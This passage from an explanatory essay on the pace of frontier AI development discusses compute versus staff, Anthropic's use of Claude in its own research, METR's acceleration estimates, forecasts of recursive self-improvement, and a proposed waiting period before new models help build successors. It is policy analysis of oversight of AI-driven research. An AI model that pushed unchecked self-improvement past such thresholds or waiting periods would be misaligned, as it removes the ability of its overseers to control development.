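Companies might also want a limit for commercial reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that frontier companies would be able to shape the rules written for them and keep newcomers out. Karpf (2026) makes a longer-standing complaint about self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that commercial incentives drive the race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He thinks regulation should change what the market rewards instead of relying on executives' goodwill. The biologists' experience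 gives his argument some support, because groups with different incentives rushed less.

### Whether chips and money matter more than people

The race between five companies counted only people, but AI research also needs computing power. Suppose that a company's rate of progress depends on its staff and its chips according to

rate = k × staff^0.3 × chips^0.7

where k is a constant and the two exponents are invented. Losing 10% of the staff slows the company by about 3%, while losing 10% of the chips slows it by about 7%.

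If one of the five companies had never existed, its rivals might also have bought its chips. If they divided all of its chips and half of its staff equally among themselves, the first success would come only about 12 days later than with all five companies, instead of three months later. A researcher who stays out of the industry doesn't reduce its supply of chips.

Similarly, investors who expect large profits can fund another company if one founder refuses to build. In the short run, chip supply limits how much that money can buy. An investor's reluctance therefore matters most if many others share it. Some investors shared such reluctance when they lowered their valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the companies' finances.

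But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup. It also saw no sign that a lack of chips, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the study. Progress requires computing power, but recent changes in pace seem to have come largely from how companies use it.

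### When AI does part of the research

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems. In September 2026 it also reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings behind the 26% figure. Neither figure measures how much Claude speeds up the research. Code that is easy to write can still take days to test, and a model could lead many small tasks while people made the few decisions that mattered most.

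METR tried to measure the speed directly, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

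METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice that pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons to doubt the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

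In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast, because AI may speed up some parts of the work and not others. If 55% of the research process goes 12 times as fast and the other 45% doesn't speed up, the whole process takes about half as long. Even if the first part took no time, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast.

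Future progress depends on whether AI starts to speed up the remaining 45%. METR's interviews suggested that people were still using AI mainly as an assistant, though there were signs it would soon do more on its own. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, less than a year away. METR was more cautious: it saw a significant risk of further acceleration but admitted it might have missed important obstacles.

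METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

As AI does more of the research, each employee's motives will probably matter less to the pace of progress, and those of the few executives who decide what the AI may work on will matter more. If a worried researcher resigns, the company keeps the model that does part of her work and can run more copies of it.

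Amodei's proposed waiting period targets that decision. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

Suppose a company finishes a model every six weeks, and each one makes research 10% faster than the last. Its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so a 14-day wait slows them by only about 3% on average. A 60-day wait would slow them by about 13%, and a 90-day wait by about 18%, because they would usually be one or more models behind. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, even the 14-day wait would keep them a full model behind and slow them by 9%. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as research speeds up, which is when Amodei thinks it will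 be needed most.

Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. Safety work can be hard to distinguish from capabilities work, because a researcher who uses the new model to make its successor more reliable may also make the successor more capable.
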